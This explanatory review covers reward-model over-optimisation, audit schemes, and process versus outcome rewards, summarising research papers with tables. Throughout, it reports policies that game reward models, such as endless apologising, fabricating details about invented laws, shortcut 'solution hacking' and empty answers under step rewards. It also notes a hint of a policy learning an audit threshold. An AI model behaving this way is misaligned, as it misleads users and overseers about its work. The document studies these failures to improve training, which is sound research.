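| Reward model | Latest only; ensemble of all rounds; average of their parameters | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
| Starting policy | The supervised policy; last round's final policy; a blend of last round's starting and final policies | The supervised policy |

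In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised policy kept a positive gold reward even at that distance, however the researchers combined the data. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but the improvements levelled off after three rounds.

Some over-optimisation remained under every design. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, most rapidly in the first round. Repeated labelling seems to delay over-optimisation until a higher KL divergence but not prevent it.

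Keeping the data from every round gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, that reward model had four times as many comparisons as the first, and the extra data probably explains much of its lead. But a reward model trained only on the latest round also prevented the collapse, with no more data than the first, which agrees with Anthropic's controlled comparison.

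Combining reward models from different rounds worked less well than combining the data from those rounds. With proxies of 70 million parameters, neither the ensemble nor the averaged model did significantly better than the latest reward model alone. With proxies of 160 million, ensembles did almost as well as keeping all the data, but they require running several reward models at once.

The choice of starting policy mattered because training with a new reward model does not undo what a policy learned from the old one. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the responses, which leaves later training with few distinct responses to select from. Blending the parameters of earlier policies gave steady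 improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover. Restarting is safer, but it discards any real progress along with the exploits.

The simulation leaves out the hardest part of real labelling, which is that human labellers disagree, get tired and change their minds. Its gold model applies the same standard in every round.

### A reward model that reads the policy's internal states

People cannot label responses as fast as a policy changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step without new human labels. R2M uses the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token before it predicts the next one.

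1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the system records its last-layer hidden states.
2. A small attention layer extracts information from these states and blends it with the reward model's own representation of the response. The blend starts with the reward model's representation alone, whose weight later falls to 60–70%.
3. The reward model scores the blend, and the policy trains on the scores.
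4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt become a new "preferred" and "rejected" pair. These pairs train the attention layer and the final scoring layer, while the rest of the reward model stays fixed.

An extra term in the loss widens the differences between scores for the same prompt, since responses become more alike late in training.

The table shows results with RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares each response with others to the same prompt. The win rates are based on language models' judgments, and those for the chat task are corrected for length.

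| Reward model | Chat win rate (8-billion-parameter policy) | Summary win rate (2.8-billion-parameter policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The hidden states evidently help, but only once the reward model has learned to use them. Updating the scoring layer on its own judgements, without the hidden states, made the summaries worse than not updating it.

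Huang, Xia and colleagues illustrate the problem with a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this pattern and kept apologising until training collapsed. They also sorted responses by hand into exploits and normal answers, and found that hidden states were more alike within each group (average similarities of 0.67 and 0.75) than between the groups (0.45). A reward model with access to the hidden states could therefore distinguish exploits from normal answers.

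Telling responses apart does not reveal which is better, though. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives an apology a score of 3, and the other responses to the prompt score 1, 0 and −1. R2M then labels the apology "preferred" and trains the reward model to rank it above the response that scored −1, which reinforces the mistake. This example illustrates the problem but does not test whether R2M corrects it. The theory does not settle this either, because the error bounds for R2M and for a fixed reward model contain the same term for the policy's drift. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude in their survey of reward hacking that purely self-generated rewards often fail and that outside human preference data is still necessary.

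### How often to audit

A more reliable judge can also check a small share of responses during training. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, borrow this idea from the economics of tax evasion. With probability p, the training system audits a response and replaces its proxy reward with

gold reward − F · max(0, proxy reward − gold reward − τ)

F sets the size of the fine, and τ is a tolerance that 90% of the supervised policy's responses meet. With τ = 0.5, a response with a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of 0.5 receives 2 if it isn't audited. An audit reduces that to −4.5 with F = 5 and to −49.5 with F = 50.

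The experiments kept the audit probability p times the fine F at 1, so the expected fine was the same whether audits were rare with large fines or frequent with small ones. In each run, a policy with 1.7 billion parameters generated about 307,000 responses. Two larger reward models supplied the gold reward, and two language models from another family judged the trained policy against the supervised one.

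| Audits | Responses audited | F | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 66.6% |
| 2%, at random | 6,100 | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5%, at random | 15,400 | 20 | 70.9% |
| 5%, at random, no fine | 15,400 | 0 | 68.0% |
| 20%, at random | 61,400 | 5 | 71.4% |
| Targeted | 25,200 | 20 | 73.1% |
| Every response, gold reward only | 307,200 | – | 75.7% |

Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones, by about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in frequency. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute part of this to the rare penalties being so large that a few responses dominated each update. GRPO commonly divides rewards by the spread within a group, which their algorithm did not do, so the effect might differ under GRPO. Most of the gain came from raising the audit rate from 2% to 5%. Raising it from 5% to 20% required four times as many audits and added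 half a point, well within the variation between runs.

The targeted audits checked responses that the proxy scored much higher than a second reward model did. Per audit, they raised the win rate about as much as random audits did. Their number was harder to control, because the two reward models disagreed more as the policy changed, and the share of audited responses rose from a planned 5% to 8.2%. There was also a small excess of responses just below the audit threshold, about 3.7%, as if the policy had begun to learn the rule, but the difference from random audits was not statistically clear.

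### What labels cost and what they permit

In these experiments, an audit requires only a call to a larger reward model. With human auditors, auditing 5% of one run would require about 15,000 judgements during the run's roughly eight hours. Bai and colleagues needed about five weeks to collect 22,000 comparisons. Human audits would also require a score on the same scale as the proxy reward, and comparisons provide only differences between scores.

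More labels allow more optimisation. Wang, Du and colleagues picked the best of 64 responses and measured how much of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. The share was 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. The first fourfold increase in labels cut the share by 17 percentage points and the second by 8.

Choosing which responses to label can reduce the number of labels needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) updated the reward model and the policy as choices arrived, and used an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to select comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched ordinary training on 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect a thousandfold saving at a million labels. The tenfold saving reflects several changes, so it does not show how much fresh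 labels alone contributed.

Groups that can't afford human labels often use a model to label responses instead. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, train a preference model on open datasets and use it to label each new batch. The responses in each batch are new, but the preference model's labels can become less reliable as the policy changes, just as a reward model's scores can.

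Given these costs, a sensible default seems to be two or three rounds of human labelling, keeping all the data and restarting the policy each time. After that, the same money may be better spent on more careful labels.

### When the labellers are fooled

New labels correct a reward model only where the labellers judge responses better than it does. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", yet the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking. The workers agreed with the researchers' choices only about 63% of the time.

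Suppose labellers choose the answer with a dead link 60% of the time when the answers are otherwise equal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the link then adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to the reward. Collecting a million more labels would average out random errors, but it would only make the estimate of this shared mistake more precise. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of including the link by exp(ln(1.5)/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

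Further rounds of labelling can make this worse. If training has made wrong answers more convincing, as it did for the evaluators in the reading and programming experiments, labellers miss more errors in each new batch, and the next reward model learns from their choices to favour those errors.

Problems can also come from the question labellers are asked. For harmful requests, Bai and colleagues asked labellers to pick the more harmful response, so the data showed what to avoid but not what a thoughtful reply looks like. Some early policies then recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. More answers to the same question would not have supplied examples of thoughtful replies, and the researchers planned to ask for the best response instead.

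To catch factual errors, a labeller needs time, sources or a way to test the answer. Wang, Du and colleagues asked their trained policies about invented things, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". Policies trained against one of the proxies made up details in at least 97% of cases. On the supervised policies' responses, the gold reward models scored such inventions about one standard deviation below honest admissions of uncertainty, so an audit could catch them. A labeller who never looks up the act could easily reward a made-up answer for being specific.

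## Choosing between rewarding the final answer and rewarding the steps

Tasks with a verifiable reward don't need labellers, who cannot correct errors they miss. But a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and a single pass or fail is the only feedback on all of them. A reward for each step is more informative, but it usually comes from a learned model and has that model's weaknesses.

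### One number for ten steps

Suppose a policy attempts a problem in ten steps. The first eight are correct, the ninth drops a minus sign, and the tenth therefore gives the wrong answer, so the outcome reward is 0. If 4 of the 16 solutions in the GRPO group are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. GRPO applies the −0.58 to every token of the failed solution, so training discourages the eight correct steps as well as the dropped minus sign.

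These misplaced penalties partly cancel over many samples. Suppose each of ten steps is independently correct 90% of the time, and the answer is right only when all ten are. Then 35% of solutions succeed. A correct first step raises the chance of success to 39%, while a wrong one lowers it to zero, so correct steps earn more reward on average than wrong ones. But the penalties cancel only if similar steps appear in many solutions, and a typical failed solution penalises between eight and nine correct steps out of ten.

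Hard problems give even less feedback. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 solutions contain no correct one. In those groups, all 16 rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) makes a similar point about training reward models. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error, so the label "wrong" adds little information. If 99% of solutions fail, the label carries about 0.015 bits. If the first error is equally likely to be at any of ten steps, its location adds another 3.3 bits.

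PPO's value model could in principle help with credit assignment, but *DeepSeek-R1* explains why this is difficult for long chains of reasoning. The policy often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the final reward is hard to predict from a partial solution.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first broad comparison of the two approaches on a language task. At DeepMind, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model answered incorrectly. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

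For the outcome-based version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers kept those with the correct answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process. For the process-based version, they trained the model to imitate complete human-written solutions. They also trained an outcome reward model and a process reward model, and used them to choose solutions for further training. In testing, each model wrote 96 solutions, and either a vote or a reward model selected one.

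| Training | Selection in testing | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with correct answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Own solutions chosen by the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
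| Human-written solutions, then the outcome reward model's choices | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then the PRM's choices | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows have nearly the same final-answer error, although outcome-based training used only one to four tokens of human-supplied answer per problem and imitation used hundreds. Their reasoning errors differ much more. For example, one problem was to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The outcome-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", but still multiplied six by two and gave the correct answer, 12.

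The last two rows are less favourable to step labels. The outcome reward model did as well as the PRM, although it had learned only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a wrong step is less likely to make the final answer wrong.

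The reasoning error rates are also uncertain, because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. Counting only errors that both raters marked gives 7.9% and 4.8% for the first two rows, while counting errors that either rater marked gives 31.7% and 18.0%. The outcome-based figure is higher by either count, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. The PRM also had little data, fewer than 10,000 step labels.

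### PRM800K and selection among samples

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 80 times as many labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, mostly from MATH, a collection of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. For most of the project, they stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step.

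The researchers mainly chose to label solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. Each of these contained at least one error that the PRM had missed, so labelling them was especially informative. In a smaller simulation, labels on solutions selected this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen solutions.

They scored a whole solution by multiplying the PRM's probabilities that each step was correct. If the PRM gives every step in a ten-step solution a probability of 0.98, the score is 0.82. If it gives the ninth step 0.10 instead, the score falls to 0.08.

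When the process reward model (PRM) chose from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It did better than an outcome reward model or a majority vote at every number of samples, and its lead grew with more samples. The table shows results on 234 questions from exams too recent to have been in the training data, with 100 solutions per question.

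| Exam | PRM | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All questions | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

Lightman and colleagues had trained the two reward models on different solutions, so they repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions. The large PRM labelled these solutions in place of people. Models trained on step labels were still clearly better at selecting solutions than models trained on outcome labels, at every amount of data they tried. Outcome labels from the large PRM also worked better than labels based on checking final answers, because the PRM could reject a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning.

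Lightman and colleagues think scale explains why their result differs from Uesato and colleagues'. In their own simulation, reward models trained on a few step-labelled solutions did about as well as those trained on many outcome-labelled ones, and outperformed them when given more step-labelled solutions.

However, this experiment only tested selection, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. Choosing the best of 1,860 samples moves at most 6.5 nats from the original model, and the policy never learns to write text that the PRM overrates. The experiment therefore shows that a PRM can be better at judging ordinary solutions, but not that it stays accurate when a policy is trained against it.

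Lightman and colleagues also argue that step labels are safer, since training on them directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Others worry that rewarding written reasoning teaches a model to write reasoning that its judge rates highly, which would make the reasoning less informative to the people overseeing the model.

### DeepSeek's case against step rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, lists the company's three reasons:

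1. It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.
3. A learned judge of steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it complicates the whole process.

The first two problems are worse in long reasoning than in the short solutions that Lightman and colleagues labelled. One of R1's predecessors squared both sides of an equation twice, stopped with "Wait, wait", and began again. Squaring was a valid step that made little progress, and the decision to start again contained no mathematics to mark right or wrong. A judge that penalises every abandoned attempt might also make the policy less likely to check its own work. Labelling is expensive too, although *MM-PRM* (2025) describes an automatic alternative that estimates a step's correctness from how often sampled continuations reach the right answer.

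"Inevitably" is a strong word for what DeepSeek elsewhere calls an observation, but later experiments give it some support. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that policies trained on step scores have ended up writing empty or single-step answers. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward kept rising after task success had peaked. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns against relying on PRMs as the main reward, though it says they improve credit assignment.

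DeepSeek's objection to hacking is not specific to steps, since the company also rejected learned outcome rewards for reasoning tasks. It used rules instead:

reward = accuracy + format

For mathematics, accuracy was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For programming, the system ran the code against tests, and for science it checked multiple-choice answers. The format reward only required the policy to put its reasoning between specified markers.

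This was enough to train R1-Zero, a version of the model that learned to reason without any human-written solutions. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward gave no direct information about any reasoning step, so the policy had to learn from about 5.3 million attempts, 512 in each of 10,400 training steps. Some were tens of thousands of tokens long. A sparse reward can therefore be enough when generating solutions takes little compute and the initial model already solves some of the problems.

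The reward also did not constrain the reasoning, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

### Checking steps by rule

DeepSeek compared a learned judge of steps with a fixed check of answers, so both the type of scorer and the thing being scored differed. A fixed check can also score steps if worked solutions are available. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) tried this in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), using GRPO on a model of only 0.5 billion parameters. Their process reward was the share of the policy's steps that matched a calculation in GSM8K's reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

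| Reward | Accuracy on 1,319 test problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% |
| Answer only | 53.8% |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% |
| Steps only | 63.7% |

The ten-point lead of step rewards over answer rewards is substantial, but each figure comes from a single training run. Giving steps a small weight led to lower accuracy than giving them none. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards conflicted, but the dip could also be ordinary variation between runs, which would make the ten-point lead less certain too. The untrained model answered without writing out any reasoning, so part of every improvement over it may come from reasoning before answering.

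Their method helps more with sparse rewards than with credit assignment. It adds the step checks into one score for the whole response, so the solution that fails at step nine might receive 0.8 instead of 0, but without identifying where the error is. It also gives no credit for a valid calculation that the reference solution doesn't use. Since the last calculation in a reference solution usually produces the answer, even the "steps only" reward partly depends on the final answer.

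Better accuracy did not mean better reasoning. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the step-trained model's solutions were logically sound throughout, compared with 40% for the answer-trained model and 56% for the untrained one. The model trained on a mixture of both rewards, with 90% of the weight on steps, did best at 60%. The step-trained model often wrote long solutions with repeated or contradictory steps. Forty-five problems are too few to rank the methods with confidence, but these figures contradict the abstract's statement that step rewards alone gave more valid reasoning.

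### Right answers by the wrong method

A final-answer reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a derivation that reaches the same answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how often current models reach a correct answer by "solution hacking", which means using a shortcut that replaces the reasoning a problem is meant to test. Examples include guessing a formula, generalising from a few cases, and trying candidates until one fits. The rate was 2.2% on common mathematics problems, 28.3% on Olympiad problems and 37.4% on HLE, a benchmark of very hard questions. Shortcuts accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of the correct answers, depending on the model.

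One model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby odd numbers until it found six primes with that product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched instead of using number theory. That seems harsh, since a number has only one prime factorisation, so the multiplication proves the answer. Another model wrote, "I will bet on a small solution I missed", and then checked a guess, which is much harder to defend.

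The rates depend on an automatic judge, which Ren and colleagues compared with experts on 300 solutions. The judge detected only 61% of the shortcuts the experts identified, so the researchers describe their rates as lower bounds. But the same figures imply that the experts considered about a third of the solutions the judge flagged to be sound, so the true rates could be either lower or higher than reported.

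The researchers also told a model to avoid shortcuts and to decline to answer if it had no valid derivation. On a set of hard mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%.

Ren and colleagues tested finished models, so they did not show that final-answer rewards caused the shortcuts. But such a reward would reinforce them, because it gives a successful guess as much credit as a proof. Shortcuts were especially common on problems with short, easily checked answers, the kind that suit a verifiable reward. Checking the steps would not necessarily help, because a model can test each candidate in a search correctly even when the search cannot replace a derivation. A user who needs only the six primes has no reason to object to the search.

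### Checks that accept wrong answers

A rule-based check can also be wrong. A program may pass every test and still fail on other inputs, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment with the two easiest tests. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes such failures more common. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites studies in which training still worked with a verifier that was wrong up to 20% of the time, and others in which training amplified a small initial tendency to cheat.

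According to the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, training should not change the mix of accepted answers to a given prompt, because it multiplies the probability of every response with the same reward by the same factor. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 30% of the time, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 3% of the time, and rejected answers otherwise. With a very weak KL penalty, the optimal policy gives the right answer 91% of the time and the accepted wrong answer 9% of the time. The wrong answer becomes three times as common, but it makes up one in eleven accepted answers both before and after training.

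Actual training can depart from this prediction because all prompts share the same parameters. Li and colleagues showed this with a tiny model that learned to multiply single digits. For each of 64 problems, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer but kept the number of verifier errors constant.

Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, the figure fell to 2.5% after training, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all the problems shared one accepted wrong answer, 16.0% of accepted answers were wrong after training, and true accuracy was 84.0%. When the verifier rejects an answer on one problem, training makes the policy less likely to give that answer on other problems, including the few where the verifier would accept it. If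 the verifier accepts the same wrong answer on every problem, there are no rejections to counteract the reward for it.

The rise from 12.8% to 16.0% was within the variation between runs, but at three times the learning rate, the share of wrong answers rose by 60 percentage points. Multiplication with two-digit answers is also very different from the tasks that language models train on. The experiment still gives a plausible reason to fix systematic errors first, such as a judge that accepts the same empty opening line for any question. In another test by Li and colleagues, two corrections that removed the same number of verifier errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points.

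### Tasks with no answer to check

Many tasks have no final answer that a program can check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training problems because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. For writing and similar tasks, it used human-annotated examples and kept reinforcement learning short. It describes longer training on such tasks as an unsolved problem.

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome rewards where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process rewards elsewhere. Question answering can call for process rewards even when the answers are short, because a user can't easily trust an answer without seeing its sources.

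They also give a safety argument for judging actions one at a time. An assistant trained to maximise users' overall satisfaction could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action when it happens, a later change in the user's preferences does not increase the reward for the action that caused it.

Rewarding the steps requires judges who understand each one. In chip design, for example, a program can measure the finished layout's area and power consumption, but judging each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge.

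## Defining and labelling the steps of a chain of reasoning

To judge a step, people must first decide where it begins and ends and what makes it good. A language model writes a continuous stream of tokens, and Pan and colleagues point out that a step can span any number of them. The text doesn't determine a step's boundaries or how to measure its quality, so every process reward model (PRM) depends on conventions its developers chose.

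### Where one step ends and the next begins

The most common convention is to split a solution into steps at its blank lines. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this for about 500,000 problems at Alibaba. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the same rule in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*.

One of Jia and colleagues' examples shows how much the choice matters. The problem is to count the ways 6 German, 5 French and 3 Italian delegates can sit in a row if each country's delegates stay together. The third block of the solution explains which numbers to multiply, then calculates 6 × 720 × 120 × 6 = 6 × 518,400 = 3,104,400. The last figure should be 3,110,400.

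| Way of splitting | What happens to the third block |
|---|---|
| At blank lines | One step, which is wrong |
| At sentence ends | A correct explanation, then a wrong calculation |
| By a model's judgement | Possibly three steps, with only the last multiplication wrong |

Splitting at blank lines takes almost no computation and always gives the same result for the same text, but it depends on layout, which the policy controls. During training, the policy can merge ten steps into one by leaving out the blank lines. Splitting into sentences depends less on layout, but many sentences ("Next, consider the French delegates") contain nothing to judge. A language model can split by meaning, but this takes an extra call for each solution, and the boundaries may change from one run to the next.

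Smaller steps locate an error more precisely but can lose the context needed to judge them. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore start with coarse blocks, which a language model divides further only where its checks disagree. On 400 school mathematics solutions, their full method found the first wrong step in 68.1% of the faulty ones, compared with 50.7% without the finer splitting.

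The number of steps also affects any score that multiplies the steps' probabilities. The earlier ten-step solution, with a probability of 0.98 for every step, scored 0.82. If the same text were split into 30 steps, each with that same probability, it would score 0.55.

### Valid, useful or the first to go wrong

A step's label can indicate at least three different things: whether the step is valid given the previous steps, whether it raises the chance of reaching the right answer, or whether it is the first error in the solution.

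Here is an invented solution to the problem of adding up the multiples of 3 between 1 and 20. The third column gives the number of correct answers when a model continues eight times from the end of each step. Starting from the problem alone, the model answers correctly six times out of eight.

| Step | Valid? | Correct continuations | Change in success rate | First-error label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
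| 1. The multiples are 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. | Yes | 7 of 8 | +0.125 | Correct |
| 2. Three of them are odd. | Yes | 7 of 8 | 0 | Correct |
| 3. The sum is 3 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 3 × 20 = 60. | No | 3 of 8 | −0.5 | First error |
| 4. Wait, 1 to 6 add up to 21, so the sum is 3 × 21 = 63. | Yes | 8 of 8 | +0.625 | After the error |
| 5. The answer is 63. | Yes | 8 of 8 | 0 | After the error |

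Step 2 is true but does not help solve the problem, so it gets full marks for validity and none for progress. Step 4 makes the most progress because it corrects the error in step 3, but it does not count under the first-error rule because it comes after that error. A valid step can also lower the chance of success, for example by starting on a method that the model rarely manages to finish.

A step's success rate is also a different measure from how much the step changes that rate. Step 2 has a high success rate of 0.875, but the rate was already 0.875 after step 1.

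Zhang and colleagues call a model used to answer the first question a PRM and one used to answer the second a value model. But researchers often train PRMs on labels that measure the chance of success.

The first-error rule avoids having to label steps that follow correctly from an earlier error, which the validity test does not settle. Suppose the solution had continued from the incorrect 60 with "half of 60 is 30". Reasonable people could label that step either way. Jia and colleagues therefore label the solution up to each step, not the step alone. Once a solution contains an error, every longer version of it does too.

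Most tests of process reward models (PRMs) require the model to find only the first wrong step. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, lists several such benchmarks. PRMBench instead sorts errors into types under the headings of simplicity, soundness and sensitivity, so it can treat a needless step differently from a false one.

The rule fits badly when a model corrects itself, as in step 4. Jia and colleagues suggest deleting whatever the model has retracted and judging only the derivation that remains. After step 4, the false sum of 60 would disappear and the solution would count as sound again. They offer this as a conceptual extension and have not tested it.

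### What human labels cost

People can answer any of the three questions if the instructions are clear. PRM800K combines two of them, because its neutral label covers correct steps that make no progress. Its labellers would probably have marked the first three steps of the solution above as positive, neutral and negative. They usually stopped after the first negative step.

Zhang and colleagues call the cost of such labelling prohibitive but give no figure. At an assumed one minute per step, PRM800K's 800,000 labels would take more than 13,000 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work for one person. Labellers also need to know enough mathematics to follow each argument, so harder problems take more time and require people who are harder to find.

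### Labels from sampled continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a computer procedure that needs only the final answer to each problem. They define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimate it by a Monte Carlo method, which means by random sampling:

1. Cut the solution off after the step in question.
2. Have a language model, the completer, write N continuations from that point.
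3. Compare each final answer with the known one.
4. Give the step a soft label, the share of continuations that are correct, or a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation is correct and 0 otherwise.

With N = 8, the wrong third step in the example gets a soft label of 3/8 = 0.375, because three continuations corrected the error and reached the right answer. Its hard label is 1, the same as for a correct step. Math-Shepherd used hard labels in training, for convenience, so it would have trained its PRM to score this step as correct.

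The opposite mistake happens on hard problems. If a correct opening step leads the completer to the right answer only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, and the step gets a hard label of 0. A wrong step from which the completer still reaches the right answer 10% of the time gets a hard label of 1 with probability 57%, compared with 34% for the correct step.

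More continuations would make the soft labels more precise. With eight continuations, a label of 0.375 has a standard error of about 0.17. But even a perfectly precise label would measure how often this completer reaches the correct answer from the step, so the same wrong step would score higher with a stronger completer.

The labels still help in choosing among finished solutions. When a 70-billion-parameter model generated 256 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, Math-Shepherd's PRM picked a correct answer for 44.5% of the problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote.

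The procedure needs no human labellers, but it takes a lot of computation. Math-Shepherd's training set contains about 440,000 solutions. If they averaged six steps each, labelling every step would take about 21 million continuations.

### Searching for the first error

Finding only the first error takes much less sampling than checking every step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo et al., 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which uses binary search. For a ten-step solution with a wrong answer, it first samples continuations from step 5. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the method treats the first five steps as sound and searches the second half. If none does, it searches the first half. Four checks are enough to narrow ten steps to one. At eight continuations per check, that takes 32 continuations instead of the 80 needed to check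 every step.

Binary search for the first error in a solution can take fewer checks if it starts from a better position. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports, based on 22,000 wrong solutions, that the position of the first error is strongly related to the problem's difficulty, so its method uses difficulty to choose where to start. In its illustration, ordinary binary search starts at step 5 and needs three checks to find an error at step 3, while the adapted search starts at step 3 and needs two.

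Binary search reliably finds the first wrong step only if no continuation can recover from it. If three of eight continuations from a wrong step still reach the correct answer, the search treats that step as correct and moves on to later steps. It then marks the error at the first point from which no sampled continuation succeeded, which may come well after the actual mistake.

Luo and colleagues tested their labels by using a PRM trained on them to weight the votes of 64 solutions to each problem. On the same 500 competition problems, accuracy with Google's Gemini Pro was 69.4%, compared with 67.2% for an unweighted vote, and OmegaPRM's labels did better than those from PRM800K or Math-Shepherd. These gains are in choosing answers, which a PRM can do well without locating the errors in bad solutions.

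### Which labels teach a model to find errors

*ProcessBench* (2024) tests error-finding directly. It has 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, or marked that there was none. They come from four sets of problems of increasing difficulty: GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2 · E · C / (E + C)

E is the share of incorrect solutions in which the model correctly identifies the first error, and C is the share of correct solutions that it marks as correct. A model that marks every solution as correct has C = 100% but E = 0, so its F1 is 0.

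The benchmark also shows that a correct final answer is a poor substitute for checking the steps. Among solutions with a correct answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

Zhang and colleagues used ProcessBench to compare three kinds of training label, each with a 7-billion-parameter PRM. The first PRM was trained on 860,000 samples with Monte Carlo labels, the second on the same samples with labels from a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged each step, and the third on PRM800K. The last column gives their average accuracy at picking the best of eight solutions on seven sets of problems, three of which also supply problems to ProcessBench.

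| Labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
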